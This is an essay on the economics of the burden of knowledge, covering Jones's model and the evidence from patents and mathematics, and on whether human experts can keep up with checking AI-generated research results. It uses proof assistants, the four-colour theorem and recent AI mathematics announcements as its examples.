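# The burden of knowledge and whether humans can still check AI research

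## What it means to check a research result

Checking a research result means establishing that it is correct. Researchers have mostly done this for one another, with people of similar training looking for mistakes in each published finding. Two developments make this harder. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have more to learn before they can make discoveries, which economists call the burden of knowledge. They have found that researchers now train for longer, specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams, which probably leaves fewer people able to judge any one result. AI systems have also begun to produce results faster than experts can read them, and some of these results are too long for anyone to read. This raises the question of whether humans can still check such work. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified on 21 November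 that a proof of this famous conjecture about prime numbers was correct, although the proof ran to 17 million lines of computer code and mathematicians had yet to explain its new ideas.

Whether humans checked that proof depends on what "checked" means, and people use the word for at least four activities. They may mean confirming by any sound method that the result is correct, or repeating the work to see whether it comes out the same. They may also mean understanding why the result holds, well enough to use the idea elsewhere, or trusting someone who vouches for it. Only confirming, also called verification, is checking in the strict sense. The other three matter here because people easily do one of the four and believe they have done another.

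### A factorisation, a long proof and a drug trial

Finding the factors of 8051 takes more work than checking them. Someone who tries the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) fails 22 times before reaching 83 and finding that 8051 equals 83 × 97. Checking that answer takes a single multiplication: 83 × 100 is 8300, and subtracting 83 × 3, or 249, leaves 8051. Repeating the search would not make the result more certain. The pair of factors is a certificate, meaning something supplied with a result that lets others confirm it quickly without repeating the search that found it.

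Multiplying 83 by 97 confirms that they are factors of 8051 but doesn't explain why. They are factors because 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², and a difference of two squares always splits into two factors, in this case (90 − 7) and (90 + 7). A reader who sees this can also factorise 8091 as 87 × 93 without searching. A pupil who copies the answer from a friend is trusting the friend and hasn't checked the answer.

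Not every result has a certificate this convenient. The nearby number 8053 is prime, so there are no factors to show. A reader using school methods has to try all 24 primes up to 89, which is the same work the person making the claim had to do. Mathematicians have devised certificates for large primes, but using them takes some theory. Much of the disagreement about checking AI research is over how many results are easy to check once found, like the factors of 8051, and how many take as much work to check as to produce, like the primality of 8053 by school methods.

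Suppose a journal sends a 200-page proof to two referees, experts who advise it on whether to publish. They spend a year on the proof and report no errors. They have partly confirmed it, though perhaps not line by line, and if they are good, they understand much of it. Others in the field who see the paper in print and cite the theorem are trusting two people whose names they probably don't know.

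This usually works, but there are exceptions. Alfred Kempe announced a proof in 1879 that four colours suffice for any map, and it stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw (*The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof*, Quanta Magazine, 2026). A proof can also become harder to check as the people who understand it leave the field. *New Math Book Rescues Landmark Topology Proof* (Quanta Magazine, 2021) reported that few mathematicians understood Michael Freedman's proof in topology, the study of shapes, that those few were ageing out of the field, and that some of their colleagues had begun to question whether the proof was correct.

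A drug trial is different again, because reading the paper can't settle whether the result is right. Say that 400 patients take either a new drug or a dummy pill, and the patients on the drug do better. The natural check is a replication, which means repeating a study, with new or existing data, to see whether its finding holds. With the existing data, a statistician can redo the sums and confirm that the paper reports them properly, but not that the drug works. Luck may have put the healthier patients in one group, or a clinic may have recorded its outcomes carelessly, and the arithmetic might not reveal either problem. Only new patients can help rule out luck. Repeating the work, which was pointless for 8051, is therefore the main way to confirm a trial's result. These checks don't require anyone to understand how the drug works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before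 anyone worked that out.

### Knowing things through other people

A doctor who prescribes a drug based on a published trial has usually not confirmed the result or repeated the work, and may not understand why the drug works. People have relied on others' work in this way for a very long time, and researchers do it as much as anyone. The philosopher John Hardwig set out the consequences in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985).

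Hardwig describes two people, A and B. A has evidence for some claim, p. B has none, but has good reason to believe that A does. One of Hardwig's examples is the claim that laetrile, a supposed remedy, does not cure cancer, which a layman might accept from an authority on cancer research without seeing a single study. Hardwig thinks it is rational for B to believe p, and that B would usually do worse by working the matter out alone. But B's reasons are evidence that A knows the subject, and they add nothing to the case for p. A chain of people vouching for one another must therefore end with somebody who has the evidence.

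Hardwig argues that this applies to experts as well as laymen. His example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, which reported an experiment on short-lived "charmed" particles at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. William Bugg, one of the 99, described the work. Making the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups in different places then went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 that involved charm. One of those groups, with 40 physicists and technicians, spent about 60 person-years on a third of the data. Many of the 99 would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the article. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might call for, and neither they nor the theorists were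 competent to build the equipment.

Hardwig observes that scientists do not repeat one another's experiments unless the experiment is important and something about it seems fishy.

Hardwig then restates the case in abstract form. A has established m, and B has established n. C takes m on A's word and can show that o follows from it. D takes n on B's word and o on C's, and can show that p follows from n and o together. E takes p on D's word. Hardwig asks whether anyone knows p if there is no other way to reach it. He offers two answers and lets the reader choose. Either a person can know something vicariously, without holding the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or the group knows p although no member does.

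One objection is that B does have evidence for p. A thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature even to somebody who could not build a thermometer, and a careful physicist's word seems to be evidence in much the same way. Hardwig replies in a footnote with a case of two experts, one with evidence for p and the other with evidence against it. Only the first expert's own evidence can outweigh the second's, and B's confidence in the first expert adds nothing to it. This reply is not decisive, since an outsider who learns that nine specialists in ten accept p has surely learned something about p. But Hardwig needs only the weaker claim that B's reasons depend on A's, so that if A has made a mistake, B inherits it. For the same reason, more readers trusting the same two referees does not mean that a proof has been checked more times.

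Hardwig also says that bias and bad faith do less harm among peers than between experts and laymen, because peers can test one another's arguments and will expose the culprit. This safeguard depends on having peers with the time and training to do the testing.

### The four-colour theorem and the proof nobody could survey

Hardwig's chains all end with people. Some years earlier mathematicians had already met a case where the evidence sat partly inside a machine.

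Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved this four-colour theorem in 1976. If any map needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. Appel and Haken listed 1,482 arrangements of regions and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. They also showed that each arrangement is "reducible", meaning that if four colours are enough for the smaller map that remains without it, they are enough for the whole map. The smallest five-colour map would then need only four colours, so it can't exist. Their proof improved on a failed attempt by Kempe, who had used the same method with a handful of arrangements and made a mistake on one of them. Checking the much longer list took more than 1,000 hours of computer time, according to Scientific American's *How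 a Doodler's Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math*, and this was the first major theorem whose proof used a computer.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem (4CT) meant changing the concept of proof. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his argument. Mathematicians had always conceived of a proof as something that convinces, can be written out formally, and is surveyable, meaning that a person can go through it. The four-colour proof convinces and can be treated formally, but nobody could verify the computer's share of it in a lifetime. In Tymoczko's words, "no mathematician has seen a proof of the 4CT". Mathematicians therefore have to rely on the machine, and their confidence in it rests on facts about the physical world, much as a physicist's confidence in an instrument does. Tymoczko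 concluded that the computer run was a kind of experiment, and that the theorem was the first that people knew partly from experience, with the risk of error that experiments carry.

Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko used "survey" loosely, sometimes to mean taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes to mean verifying it step by step. They borrow the philosopher Bassler's distinction between local surveyability, the capacity to go through each step, and global surveyability, the capacity to grasp why those steps are sufficient to prove the theorem. This is close to the difference between confirming a result and understanding it. A computer may take over all the step-by-step checking without giving anyone a better grasp of why the proof works.

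Paul Teller objected in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the verification of a proof. If a particular reader can't follow a good mathematician's proof, it is still a proof in the ordinary sense, and Teller saw no reason to treat a computer's proof differently. Worries about a slip in the program are worries about whether the proof is correct. Womack (1993) defended the same position in *The Crucial Role of Proof*, separating the question of whether something is a proof from whether people can recognise it as one and how confident they can be. This seems right, and it refutes the claim that mathematicians needed a new concept of proof. But it doesn't much help someone deciding whether to believe the theorem, because a checker's whole job is to recognise a correct proof.

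Mathematicians at the time could not agree on which part to doubt. Secco and Pereira quote Appel's recollection of an early talk at Berkeley, where listeners over forty could not believe that a computer proof was correct and those under forty could not believe in 700 pages of hand calculation. The younger group had reason for doubt, because Kempe's hand proof had turned out to be wrong. The doubts eventually faded. A team published a simpler computer proof in 1997, with 633 arrangements, and mathematicians accepted it at once. Robin Thomas, a member of that team, wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the result was "not yet fully understood". Another proof followed in March 2026, with 8,202 arrangements and a much faster method for colouring maps, but it also needed a computer. Carsten Thomassen, who co-wrote it, told Quanta Magazine that he still wants a proof without one.

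### Proof assistants and AI research agents

Appel and Haken designed their computation around a single theorem. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is general-purpose software in which a person or an AI system writes a proof as code. A small program inside it, called the kernel, checks the proof step by step and accepts or rejects it. Users still have to trust the kernel. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), the Lean developer Joachim Breitner explains that this is why Lean's developers recommend also running proofs through several separately written checkers, in the hope that a bug in one will be absent from the others.

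An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out a research task over many steps, such as searching the literature, running calculations and writing up the outcome, with little human direction. In August 2026, Anthropic described an example in which its model Claude worked on a request about the Riemann hypothesis. Claude did not resolve the hypothesis but reached a different new result, offered to write it up as a paper, and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Two of the company's mathematicians went through the work to understand it, while a third member of staff worked with Claude on a version in Lean. The company thus treated understanding the result and confirming it as separate jobs, for different people and tools.

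Mathematics shows most clearly what AI now produces. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, reported the next day that the company had formulated its results fully in Lean. In October OpenAI released 377 results at once, most of them from a single prompt each, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). AI systems also find faults in human work. In November Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a colleague's 940-page draft proof, which another mathematician had been reading for months. Within about eight hours, several people wrote to report problems that AI models had helped them find. Checking the AI results was slower. In mid-November, Torres notes, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard pointed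 out that nobody had yet run the recommended tests on many of the October results.

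## The burden of knowledge: the model, the evidence and the doubts

Referees, like the researchers they judge, have to learn a field before they can assess new work in it. Economists have studied how long this takes and how much of a field one person can cover, although their aim was to explain invention and growth. As early as 1932, Albert Einstein wrote that science had spread enormously while "the assimilative power of the human intellect is and remains strictly limited", so that each investigator would have to work on an ever smaller section of it. Borjas and Doran quote this passage in *The Specialization of Scientists* and remark that the evidence for this often-repeated claim was indirect and anecdotal.

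The economist Benjamin Jones (2005), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, turned the worry into a model that could be tested against data. Jones starts from two observations. Nobody is born at the knowledge frontier, the edge of what is known in a field, where new results are made, and that frontier moves. One generation can leave its factories to the next fairly easily, but every newcomer has to learn what the last generation knew. If there is more to learn, newcomers can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or study a narrower range and rely on other people for the rest.

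Jones's example of the second response is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and worked out the theory with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip, and the project began to lag. According to the history Jones cites, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who knew how to do the next step.

### Knowledge as a circle

Jones pictures all knowledge as a circle with a circumference of 1. One stretch of it might be electronics, another biochemistry and another economics. An innovator, meaning anyone who makes a career of producing new ideas, picks a point on the circle and masters everything from there to a distance b to the right. This b is the person's breadth of expertise. Somebody with a b of 0.1 has mastered a tenth of the circle, and a true Renaissance man would have a b of 1. Knowledge also has a depth, D, which is the amount a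 person must learn at each point to reach the frontier. An innovator therefore learns b × D in total, and the education costs

E = (bD)^ε

where ε is a positive number that sets how fast the cost climbs. If ε is 1, learning twice as much costs twice as much. If ε is 2, it costs four times as much.

In the simple case where ε is 1, E is b times D. Suppose D doubles over some decades and innovators respond by getting 40% more education. Their breadth, b, falls to 1.4 ÷ 2, or 0.7, of what it was, so they cover 30% less of the circle than their predecessors did, despite learning more. Keeping the old breadth would have required twice as much education.

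Once trained, innovators have ideas at random. Each idea needs expertise over a stretch of the circle that starts at the innovator's own position and has length k, which varies from idea to idea. An innovator can carry out an idea alone if k is no bigger than b, and Jones writes F(b) for the probability of this. Otherwise the idea needs a team of k ÷ b people, rounded up to a whole number. If every k between 0 and 1 is equally likely and innovators have a b of 0.5, half of their ideas need one person and half need two, an average of 1.5. If b then falls to 0.35, as in the example above, 35% of ideas need one person, 35% need two and 30% need three. The average team grows by 30%, to 1.95 people, although the ideas are no broader than before.

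Narrow training might also give people narrower ideas, and then teams would grow less. Jones finds that teams still grow as long as the reach of people's ideas shrinks more slowly than their expertise, assuming all possible values of k are equally likely.

Jones ties D to productivity, X, with the formula D = X^δ, and makes no assumption about the sign of δ. A positive δ means that newcomers have more to learn as productivity rises, while a negative δ means that they have less to learn because new ideas replace or simplify old ones. Jones connects this second possibility with Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions.

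Innovators in the model weigh the cost of more breadth against the income it will bring. Given the formulas Jones chose, they do best by spending a fixed fraction of lifetime income on education, so they spend more as incomes grow, whether or not there is more to learn. Longer training by itself is therefore poor evidence that the burden of knowledge is rising. Since education spending grows at the same rate as productivity, breadth shrinks only if δ is greater than 1/ε.

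In the example, ε equals 1, so the threshold for δ is also 1. When productivity rises by 40%, innovators can get 40% more education. If δ is about 2, depth doubles and breadth falls to 0.7, as before. If δ is only 0.5, depth rises by about 18%, and the same increase in education lets people become about 18% broader. So the burden can grow while experts widen their range, and they narrow only when knowledge deepens faster than their means of learning it.

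Jones also derives what this does to economic growth. In the long run the growth rate is

g = n(1 − σ) ÷ [1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε)]

where n is the growth rate of the population and σ measures how much people in the same specialty duplicate one another's work. The term β is how strongly an innovator's output depends on breadth. The term χ is positive if existing technology makes new discoveries easier and negative if the best discoveries have already gone. With χ at 0, ε at 1 and β at 0.5, raising δ from 1 to 2 raises the bottom line from 1 to 1.5 and cuts growth by a third. A higher χ could cancel this out, so a heavier burden need not mean slower progress.

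### Six predictions and 2.9 million patents

Jones draws six predictions from the model, three about change over time and three about differences between fields. Over time, education always rises, but specialisation and teamwork rise only if δ exceeds 1/ε. At any one time, deeper fields have narrower specialists and larger teams, but people in every field get the same amount of education. This equality is surprising, because deeper fields would seem to need longer training. Jones reasons that people move into whichever field pays best until crowding brings incomes there down to the level of other fields. With equal incomes, people get equal amounts of education, and those in deeper fields use it to learn a narrower part of their field.

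To test this, Jones used records of 2.9 million patents that the United States granted between 1963 and 1999. The records name the inventors for the 2.1 million patents granted from 1975 onwards. Jones measured depth by counting the patents in each patent's citation tree, which consists of the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on.

| Prediction | What Jones measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
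| Education rises over time | Age at first patent | Up 0.6 years a decade |
| Specialisation rises over time | How often solo inventors switch fields between patents | Down 6% a decade |
| Teamwork rises over time | Inventors per patent | Up 17% a decade |
| Deeper fields have narrower specialists | Field switching, against the size of the citation tree | Less switching where trees are larger |
| Deeper fields have larger teams | Inventors per patent, against the size of the citation tree | Larger teams where trees are larger |
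| Education is the same in every field | Age at first patent in 36 fields | About 29 in 30 of the 36 |

The team-size figures are the most solid. The average patent had 1.70 inventors in 1975 and 2.25 at the end of the period, and the number rose in all 36 fields and for every type of owner. Drug patents had 2.90 inventors on average, and patents for amusement devices had 1.41.

The figures for age are weaker. Patents don't give dates of birth, so Jones wrote a program that looked up inventors' names and postcodes on a website built from public records. It found a unique match for 56,281 of the 224,152 inventors who had given a postcode. The sample covers about 7.5% of American inventors and leans towards people who were working independently, because inventors gave a postcode only when they had not yet signed over their rights to an employer. Jones acknowledges that the sample isn't random,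 and reports that adjusting for the known differences barely changed the trend. The measure of specialisation covers only people who patented alone, because an inventor in a team may move to a new field by relying on a colleague's knowledge.

Jones concedes that each trend could have some other cause. The paper's best argument combines two of them. If people learn more in total (bD goes up) while specializing more narrowly (b goes down), then the distance to the frontier (D) must have risen. If the frontier had stayed where it was, narrower specialists would have needed less education than their predecessors.

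This is a good argument if age at first patent measures how much people have learned. Inventors might also start later because employers ask for more qualifications than the work needs, or because junior posts are harder to get. Other figures on age have the same ambiguity. Jones cites data showing that the time taken to complete an American doctorate rose between 1967 and 1986. In separate work, Jones found that great inventors and Nobel laureates did their best-known work about six years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at the start, and concluded that innovators are productive over a shrinking part of their lives.

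The journal version of the burden of knowledge paper (Jones 2009) presents the facts about inventors first, then a model showing how they could all arise together. That is probably the right order, because the model fits the facts well but the patent data can't establish that the burden caused them.

### Mathematicians before and after the Soviet collapse

In some of the fields that patents cover, teams may have grown simply because laboratories did. Mathematicians need little equipment, yet the share of mathematics papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57% over the second half of the twentieth century, and the mean number of authors rose from 1.22 to 1.84. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) cites these figures from earlier research.

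Brendel and Schweitzer (2019), in *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics*, followed 48,851 researchers who had published in ten leading mathematics journals over 64 years. The average age at first publication in these journals rose, as did the number of authors per article. Single-author articles also came to cite more references, which larger teams cannot explain. Brendel and Schweitzer say only that their results "hint at" a burden of knowledge. Their caution is sensible, because competition for space in ten journals could delay a first publication there even if mathematics were no harder to learn.

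Borjas and Doran measured breadth more directly, by counting the fields in which each scientist had published. They used the labels of the American Mathematical Society, whose reviewers assign every paper in mathematics, and in neighbouring subjects such as theoretical physics, to one of 63 fields. People who started in the late 1940s published in about 3.8 fields over the next thirty years, compared with 2.9 for those who started in the late 1970s. The average scientist who began between 1945 and 1956 took 18 years to reach a third field, while the average scientist who began between 1969 and 1980 took about 30.

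Borjas and Doran do not attribute all of this to the burden of knowledge. Adam Smith argued that people specialise more when they have a larger market to trade in, and the number of publishing scientists rose from 26,012 in the 1950s to 196,617 in the 1990s. Borjas and Doran compared 44 countries and found that scientists in larger national communities were more specialised, but the effect was small. They estimated that five times as many scientists would reduce the average by 0.14 fields, while it actually fell by 0.9.

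The narrowing also stopped. Scientists who started after about 1990 published in as many fields during their first ten years as those who started just before them, or slightly more. Borjas and Doran saw no sign that the burden had lightened, and suggest that the narrowing stopped because of coauthorship. Scientists were more likely to enter a new field on papers with more authors, and some later published in that field on their own. Working in teams may make people broader, but the measure may also have become less reliable, since a mathematician can contribute a proof to a paper on fluid mechanics without learning any physics.

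All these studies follow trends over decades in which many other things also changed. Agrawal and colleagues found a case where the frontier moved suddenly, and further in some subfields than in others. Until about 1990, Soviet mathematicians could seldom travel, publish abroad or read foreign journals without government permission, and few outsiders read Russian. The Soviets were especially strong in some subfields, such as partial differential equations, and much less so in others, such as commutative algebra. When the barriers came down, mathematicians elsewhere had much more to learn, but mainly in the subfields where the Soviets had been strong. Persi Diaconis of Harvard, for example, had been stuck for 20 years on a problem about how ordered sets become disordered, and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Then a Soviet visitor told him that Soviet mathematicians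 had done a lot of work on such problems.

Agrawal and colleagues compared the three subfields with the highest Soviet share of papers (the "Soviet-rich" ones) to the three with the lowest, over the 20 years before and after 1990. They left out every paper with a Soviet author so that new partnerships with Soviet mathematicians would not affect the count.

| Subfields | Mean authors per paper, 1970–1990 | Mean authors per paper, after 1990 | Rise |
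|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet-rich | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Soviet-poor | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23% |

Dividing 1.33 by 1.23 gives 1.08, so teams grew 8% more in the subfields where the frontier had jumped. A regression that controls for lasting differences between subfields and for year-to-year changes gives the same figure. The timing also fits. The gap between the two groups had been steady since 1971, began to widen after 1990, and became statistically significant about eight years later. Email and cheap flights made collaboration easier in both groups, so they can't readily explain why teams began to grow faster in one of them after 1990.

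Other changes in the Soviet-rich subfields also support the burden-of-knowledge explanation. Non-Soviet authors there cited more Soviet work and published in about 7% fewer subject areas than expected from the comparison group. The main rival explanation is that Soviet mathematicians emigrated and competed for jobs, which might have pushed others to collaborate. Agrawal and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison for journals based in Japan, where few Soviet mathematicians went, and found the same pattern.

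*Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, published by Agrawal and colleagues in 2016, is the best evidence that the burden of knowledge is real, but it supports only a modest estimate of the burden's size. They calculate that the jump in the frontier accounts for about 24% of the growth of teams in the Soviet-rich subfields (8 of the 33 points), and they don't treat even this as a firm lower bound. The comparison rests on six subfields. When they ranked all 33 subfields on a continuous scale instead, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant.

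They also warn that researchers may absorb new knowledge more easily when it builds up slowly than when it arrives suddenly, so the Soviet case may exaggerate what happens in ordinary times. A sudden arrival may be the better comparison for the effects of AI, though, since mathematicians did not have decades to absorb OpenAI's October results.

The same event affected which mathematicians did well. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2017), in *The Pace of Change and Creative Performance*, found that generalists performed best where theoretical mathematics was changing slowly, and that specialists gained the advantage where it was changing faster. The study looked at creative work, and a specialist who does that well may still be a poor judge of a result that spans several fields. But if the finding holds more widely, a faster flow of new results gives young researchers another reason to specialize.

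### Other explanations for narrower experts and larger teams

In Jones's model, the burden of knowledge can fall as a field advances, and critics of the theory think this happens often. Their favourite example is astronomy. By the fifteenth century, anyone who wanted to improve on Ptolemy's Earth-centred system had to master centuries of measurements and an intricate set of epicycles, the small extra circles that explained why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. After Copernicus put the Sun at the centre, later astronomers could improve on his model by turning its circles into ellipses. They needed to know much less of the old system to do this, so D, in Jones's terms, had fallen.

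Few cases are this clear-cut, however. Physics students still learn Newton's mechanics, which remains an excellent approximation under everyday conditions, before Einstein's. The person who overturns a theory also has to know it well enough to show that the new one is better, so only the next generation saves the effort of learning the old one.

A milder version of the objection is more convincing. Some of what experienced researchers know is out of date, and newcomers can skip it. UCLA Anderson Review's *A Case Against Experience as a Central Driver of Innovation* describes a working paper in which Christopher Esposito argues that inventors learn their most useful ideas from collaborators between 35 and 44. This raises the possibility that obsolete knowledge hinders older inventors. Baten (2025) presents two competing predictions about teams of beginners. If the burden of knowledge is heavy,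 beginners should struggle to produce work that changes a field. But they may also be better placed to do so, because they have less invested in the established way of thinking and are more willing to take risks. If beginners can skip part of the literature, D grows more slowly than the number of published papers, so that number is a bad guide to the burden. D could still be growing fast enough to narrow people's expertise.

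Tools can also reduce how much a researcher needs to learn. A biologist can use an electron microscope without being able to build one, and a programmer can write software without knowing how to make a chip. They have passed part of the burden to the toolmaker without needing a coauthor, and AI systems may come to take on more of it. This is a fair objection to the idea that specialisation always slows research down, but it does not show that people know more. They depend on others for more of what they use, much as Hardwig's physicists did, and most of that dependence does not appear in a list of authors.

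Teams may have grown for many reasons besides the burden of knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues list cheaper communication and travel, expensive shared equipment, and a greater readiness to name as authors people who would once have appeared in the acknowledgements. Academics under pressure to publish may also spread their risk over several joint projects. Cheaper communication is the biggest problem for Jones's argument, because it could also explain why experts have become narrower. Researchers who can easily find a partner in a neighbouring field have less reason to learn that field themselves. The model leaves this out by assuming that assembling a team takes no effort or money.

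Longer training is harder to explain this way, but universities themselves may be causing it. Critics describe an academic system in which established researchers review one another's grant applications, favour safe and laborious projects, and keep adding hurdles for newcomers. An ageing profession could have similar effects. The University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* describes work on what happened after 1994, when American universities lost the right to make professors retire at 70. As the average age in a field rose, its ideas aged even faster, and young researchers came under pressure to adopt older ones.

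The burden of knowledge is probably one real cause among several. The other explanations could together account for everything in Jones's table without it, since easier communication would produce the narrow experts and large teams, and poor institutions would produce the late starts. But most patents belong to companies, and Jones found larger teams under every kind of owner, so the failings of universities can't be the whole explanation. Nor would email or bad grant committees have particularly affected the Soviet-rich subfields after 1990. Nobody has measured the burden's share as convincingly outside mathematics, and Agrawal and colleagues think it may well be smaller in fields where expensive equipment leads people to work together.

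### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

People often confuse the burden of knowledge with a broader claim about research as a whole. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) argue that each researcher now adds less to progress than researchers used to. (This is Charles Jones, a different economist.) They calculate research productivity by dividing productivity growth by the number of researchers. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, a pattern known as Moore's Law. Keeping this up takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so output per researcher has fallen to less than an eighteenth of what it was then.

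Bloom and colleagues found the same thing in agriculture. Yields of the main American crops grew by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while the research effort behind them grew between sixfold and 24-fold, according to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Matt Clancy reviews this work alongside other studies and finds it striking that research effort has risen across such varied fields.

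The burden of knowledge is one possible reason for the decline. Another is that researchers have already made the easy discoveries. Economists call this "fishing out", and it would appear as a negative χ in Benjamin Jones's model. Jones admits that productivity figures alone aren't enough to distinguish the two. Larger teams do seem to explain part of the fall in patents per American research worker. Jones notes that this figure fell by about half after 1975 and considers the fall roughly in line with the growth in team size. But a 32% increase in team size accounts for a fall of only about a quarter, so much of the fall may have other causes.

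More recent evidence suggests that ideas may not be getting harder to find. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) assembled 45 years of data on the patents of all American firms. They counted patents, whereas Bloom and colleagues had inferred the supply of ideas from growth. Patents per unit of research spending had gone up, and the link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth had stayed about as strong as ever. The part of firms' growth that patents don't explain had declined.

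Asterisk reports that, in a 2025 version of the study, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50% since 1977, although the ratio varies so much that Fort and colleagues could not be sure the increase was real. Breakthrough patents per dollar had tripled, where a breakthrough is a patent whose wording differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. Asterisk itself attributes slow growth to markets becoming worse at rewarding the most productive firms.

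Patents per research worker halved, while patents per dollar rose at the average firm. Both findings can be true because they cover different periods and use different kinds of average. A national total weights each company by its size, whereas an average across firms counts every company equally. Patents are also an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms may now patent inventions they would once have kept secret. Fort and colleagues have weakened the claim that ideas are getting harder to find, at least for American firms, but they haven't settled the question.

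Their findings are much weaker evidence against the burden of knowledge. Fort and colleagues measured how many patents a given amount of research produced, whereas Jones's case rests on how long people trained, how widely they worked across fields and how many of them it took to produce each patent. A firm can keep up its rate of invention by putting three narrow specialists on a problem that one broad engineer would once have solved, but none of the three may be able to judge the whole invention.

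## From harder discovery to harder checking: the argument step by step

If no member of a team can judge the team's whole invention, outsiders will probably struggle too, and an AI system may produce an invention with no human team behind it at all. This leads to the fear that people will lose the ability to check AI research. The full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts are becoming narrower.
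2. Checking a result takes expertise close to that needed to produce it.
3. AI systems combine fields and produce results faster than people can.
4. The supply of expert attention grows slowly.
5. So a growing share of AI research will go unchecked by people.

The share of AI results that experts can check may fall even while their checking capacity grows. Suppose experts can check 100 results a year and AI systems produce 100. If output doubles every year while checking capacity grows by 10%, after three years there are 800 results and time to check 133 of them, or about 17%. These numbers are invented, but if output keeps growing faster than checking capacity, even by a little, the share will eventually fall just as low.

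### Which premises are established

Economists have established that expertise narrowed among inventors and mathematicians in the late twentieth century, but it is less clear how far this has continued. Borjas and Doran found that newer mathematicians overall were no narrower after about 1990, but Agrawal and colleagues found that specialisation then increased in the subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been strong, relative to other subfields. Jones (2010), in *As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?*, adds that inventors in teams kept switching fields as often as before, while inventors working alone switched less often. Teams can therefore keep a breadth that individuals lose, and the same might be true of checking.

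The premise about AI's speed is established in mathematics. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began work on the Navier–Stokes problem on 1 September 2026 and announced a solution a week later. The solution took 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*. Mathematicians were still working through that proof a month later when OpenAI released its October results. *Managing Verification Debt* (Celik and Al-Hashimi, 2026) reports that these included more than 700 manuscripts on 372 families of problems, and that OpenAI later revised or withdrew some of them.

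There is less evidence that AI systems succeed by combining fields. One example is an OpenAI model that disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model used known tools in an area where nobody seems to have tried them, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. But Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thought people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true, so the model's advantage may have been that it tried to disprove it. In sciences that depend on slow experiments, the premise is still speculative.

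Expert attention grows slowly, at least over a few years. Applications to the US patent office rose 86% between 2001 and 2018, from 345,732 to 643,303. The number of examiners did not keep pace, and examiners spend only about 19 hours on each application, according to *How can innovation screening be improved?*. New experts also take a long time to train. Jones reports that three in four scientists who did Nobel-winning work before 1900 had a doctorate by the age of 25, compared with only one in five of those who did it after 1980. A student who starts a doctorate today can't help check this year's results. Over a longer period, though, checking capacity also depends on how much an expert can check in an hour, and better tools could change that.

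The argument depends most on the conjecture that checking a result takes nearly as much expertise as producing it. If this is false, a few people could check many results.

### Larger panels for narrower experts

In Jones's 2009 model of discovery, an idea that needs expertise over a stretch k of the circle of knowledge takes a team of k ÷ b people, where b is each person's breadth. Jones did not apply the model to checking, but the same reasoning extends to it. If each part of a result that spans k needs a competent checker, the check takes at least k ÷ b experts. A result that spans 6% of the circle needs at least three experts who each cover 2%. Halving their breadth to 1% doubles the minimum to six.

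This is a minimum, because it assumes that the experts' specialties lie end to end across exactly the right stretch. If specialties have fixed borders and the result starts in the middle of one, the three-person panel needs a fourth member. Somebody also has to check the places where one expert's conclusion becomes another's assumption. When a human team makes a discovery, its members already cover the stretch between them and each can vouch for a part, whereas for an AI result somebody has to assemble the whole panel.

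However, a larger panel does not necessarily spend more hours reading. Six experts who each read a sixth of a paper may take no longer in total than three who each read a third. Narrower expertise mainly adds the work of finding the right people and getting them to cooperate. More results, or results that span more fields, add reading as well.

Jones's 2010 paper similarly recommends that teams rather than individuals evaluate research. It covers patents and grants but not journal refereeing. The US patent office traditionally gave each application to a single examiner. An examiner faced with something outside their expertise can guess, which leads to mistakes, or reject it, which favours narrow ideas. Jones proposed that the office form teams from several technical units for broad applications and keep single examiners for narrow ones. Jones expected the extra cost to be small, because examiners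 would mostly be dividing the same work differently.

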